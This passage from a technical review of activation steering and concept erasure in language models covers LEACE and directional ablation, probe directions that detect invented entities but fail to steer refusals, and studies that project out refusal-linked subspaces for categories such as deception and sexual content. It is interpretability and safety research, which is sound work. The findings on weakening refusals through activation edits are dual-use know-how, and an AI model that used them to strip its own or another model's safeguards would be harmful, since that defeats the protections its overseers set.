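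Pham and colleagues suggest that estimating the covariance takes more samples than they had. The larger gap may also arise because SIR finds the right coordinate to measure but not the right direction to remove. With the tilted ovals, projecting out the probe's direction left about half of the difference between the class means.

### When ablation is the same as LEACE

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the standard way of removing a behaviour, directional ablation with the difference in means, is a special case of LEACE. The result requires the activations to have zero mean and identity covariance, as whitened activations do.

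For a two-valued concept, recall that LEACE is

x′ = x − (w·(x − μ)) δ

where w holds the weights of the best least-squares probe, scaled so that w·δ = 1. If the covariance is the identity, the best probe points along the difference in means, so the scaling gives w = δ/(δ·δ). If μ is also zero, the edit becomes

x′ = x − (x·δ) δ/(δ·δ)

which is directional ablation.

Raw activations generally meet neither condition. Ablating δ still defeats linear probes, but it can change the activations more than LEACE does, as it did for the tilted ovals. The theorem also doesn't imply that the behaviour will disappear, since LEACE is optimal only for defeating linear probes.

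Gaintseva and colleagues then extend LEACE to replacing one concept with another. Let u₁ and u₂ be the whitened covariances between the activations and the source and target labels. In whitened coordinates with a mean of zero, their edit is

x′ = x + (u₂ − u₁)(u₁·x)/(u₁·u₁)

The edit removes all of the source concept and adds the same amount of the target concept. For example, if the source direction is u₁ = (1, 0) and the target direction is u₂ = (0, 1), the point (3, 1) becomes (0, 4).

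In SDXL, an image generator, three methods could turn horses into motorcycles, but two of them also made images worse when the prompt asked for a motorcycle. The standard edit, which reflects activations across the plane perpendicular to the difference in means, lowered a score for how well those images matched "motorcycle" from 70.7 to 52.9. A version of LEACE that reverses the concept lowered it to 53.3, while MidSteer left it at 70.7.

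At the highest strength in the main results, MidSteer also reduced Llama 2 7B's toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 without lowering scores for unrelated concepts. The standard edit at that strength slightly increased toxicity and cut the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10.

MidSteer reads one direction and writes along another, but the change it makes has rank one. Its advantage comes from specifying a target and using the covariance (estimated from 50,000 samples) rather than from a larger subspace.

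### Directions that predict but do not steer

A direction can separate two groups perfectly and still be useless for controlling a model's behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real places and people and about invented ones, such as a country called Norlandia. From the fifth layer onwards, a linear probe distinguished the two with an AUC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

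The difference in means between the two groups also gave an AUC of 1.000, but adding it reduced refusals and increased invention. Its cosine with a refusal direction taken from the model's output weights was −0.06. A second direction from the output weights, for detecting invented things, had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 83 degrees.

This is consistent with the argument that a difference in means always pushes the right way, because that argument assumes that the function being steered predicts the labels better than a constant guess. The assumption failed here, since a negative cosine means that the refusal score was, on average, slightly lower for invented things than for real ones. The researchers wanted to control the response, but the labels they used described the question.

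Galeone and colleagues report that rotating the second detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal partly closed the gap. On 30 questions with plausible but false premises, refusals rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. The evidence that the rotation helped is weak, because in an earlier test on 20 invented things, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave between 80% and 90% refusals, compared with 60% without steering. The unrotated detection direction reached 85%, so it steered the model to some extent.

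Their other example was whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting. One direction from the output weights worked both for detecting the formatting and for removing it from every answer. But a direction computed from activations with and without the formatting was nearly perpendicular to the first, so a small cosine between two directions doesn't rule out control of the behaviour. Galeone and colleagues also conclude this and advise against using the angle to predict whether steering will work.

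Separation may be more informative when the labels describe the behaviour itself. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, using pairs of answers in which one showed the behaviour and the other didn't. Steering was more reliable when the two groups of answers were well separated along the difference in means, and when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions.

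The thesis concludes that behaviours that cannot be steered reliably often have nonlinear representations that one vector cannot capture. That may be right, but the activation differences from individual examples can also point in different directions because the examples are noisy or mix several behaviours, each with its own direction. Telling these explanations apart would require testing larger subspaces on the behaviours that one vector failed to steer.

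### Side effects of removing a subspace

A larger subspace can give an edit more control over the target behaviour, but it can also affect more of the model's other behaviours. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) measured this for requests in five categories, including copyright, sexual content and deception. For each category, the researchers estimated a two-dimensional subspace, projected it out, and measured how much the model's preference for the word "refuse" over "comply" changed, using the difference in log probabilities.

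The edits were barely selective. In Gemma 2 9B, projecting out a category's subspace changed the preference by an average of 5.03 for that category and 4.73 for the others. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the effect on other categories was also more than 90% of the effect on the intended one. Projecting out random two-dimensional subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, so the side effects weren't a general result of removing two directions.

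The side effects were also unequal. In Gemma, removing the subspace for deception strongly affected sexual content and harmful requests, while removing the subspace for either of those affected deception much less. Overlap between two subspaces didn't reliably predict the size of the effect. Across pairs of categories and layers, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, and the pattern differed in Mistral Small 24B. Large effects were most common when the subspaces overlapped and the removed one was also close to directions associated with the decision to refuse.

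Part of this may come from the design. Sharma and colleagues removed the directions most closely associated with the decision before measuring overlap, but left them in the subspaces they projected out of the model. An edit for copyright could therefore weaken refusal in general, even if the parts specific to copyright and deception barely overlapped. The researchers also built every category's examples from the same instructions to comply or refuse, which would make the subspaces more alike.

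They chose two dimensions because a single dimension had weaker effects and larger subspaces caused more side effects. But the weaker effects of a single dimension are hard to interpret because their method first subtracts the average difference between paired examples, as did the PCA that failed for safety refusal in Llama.
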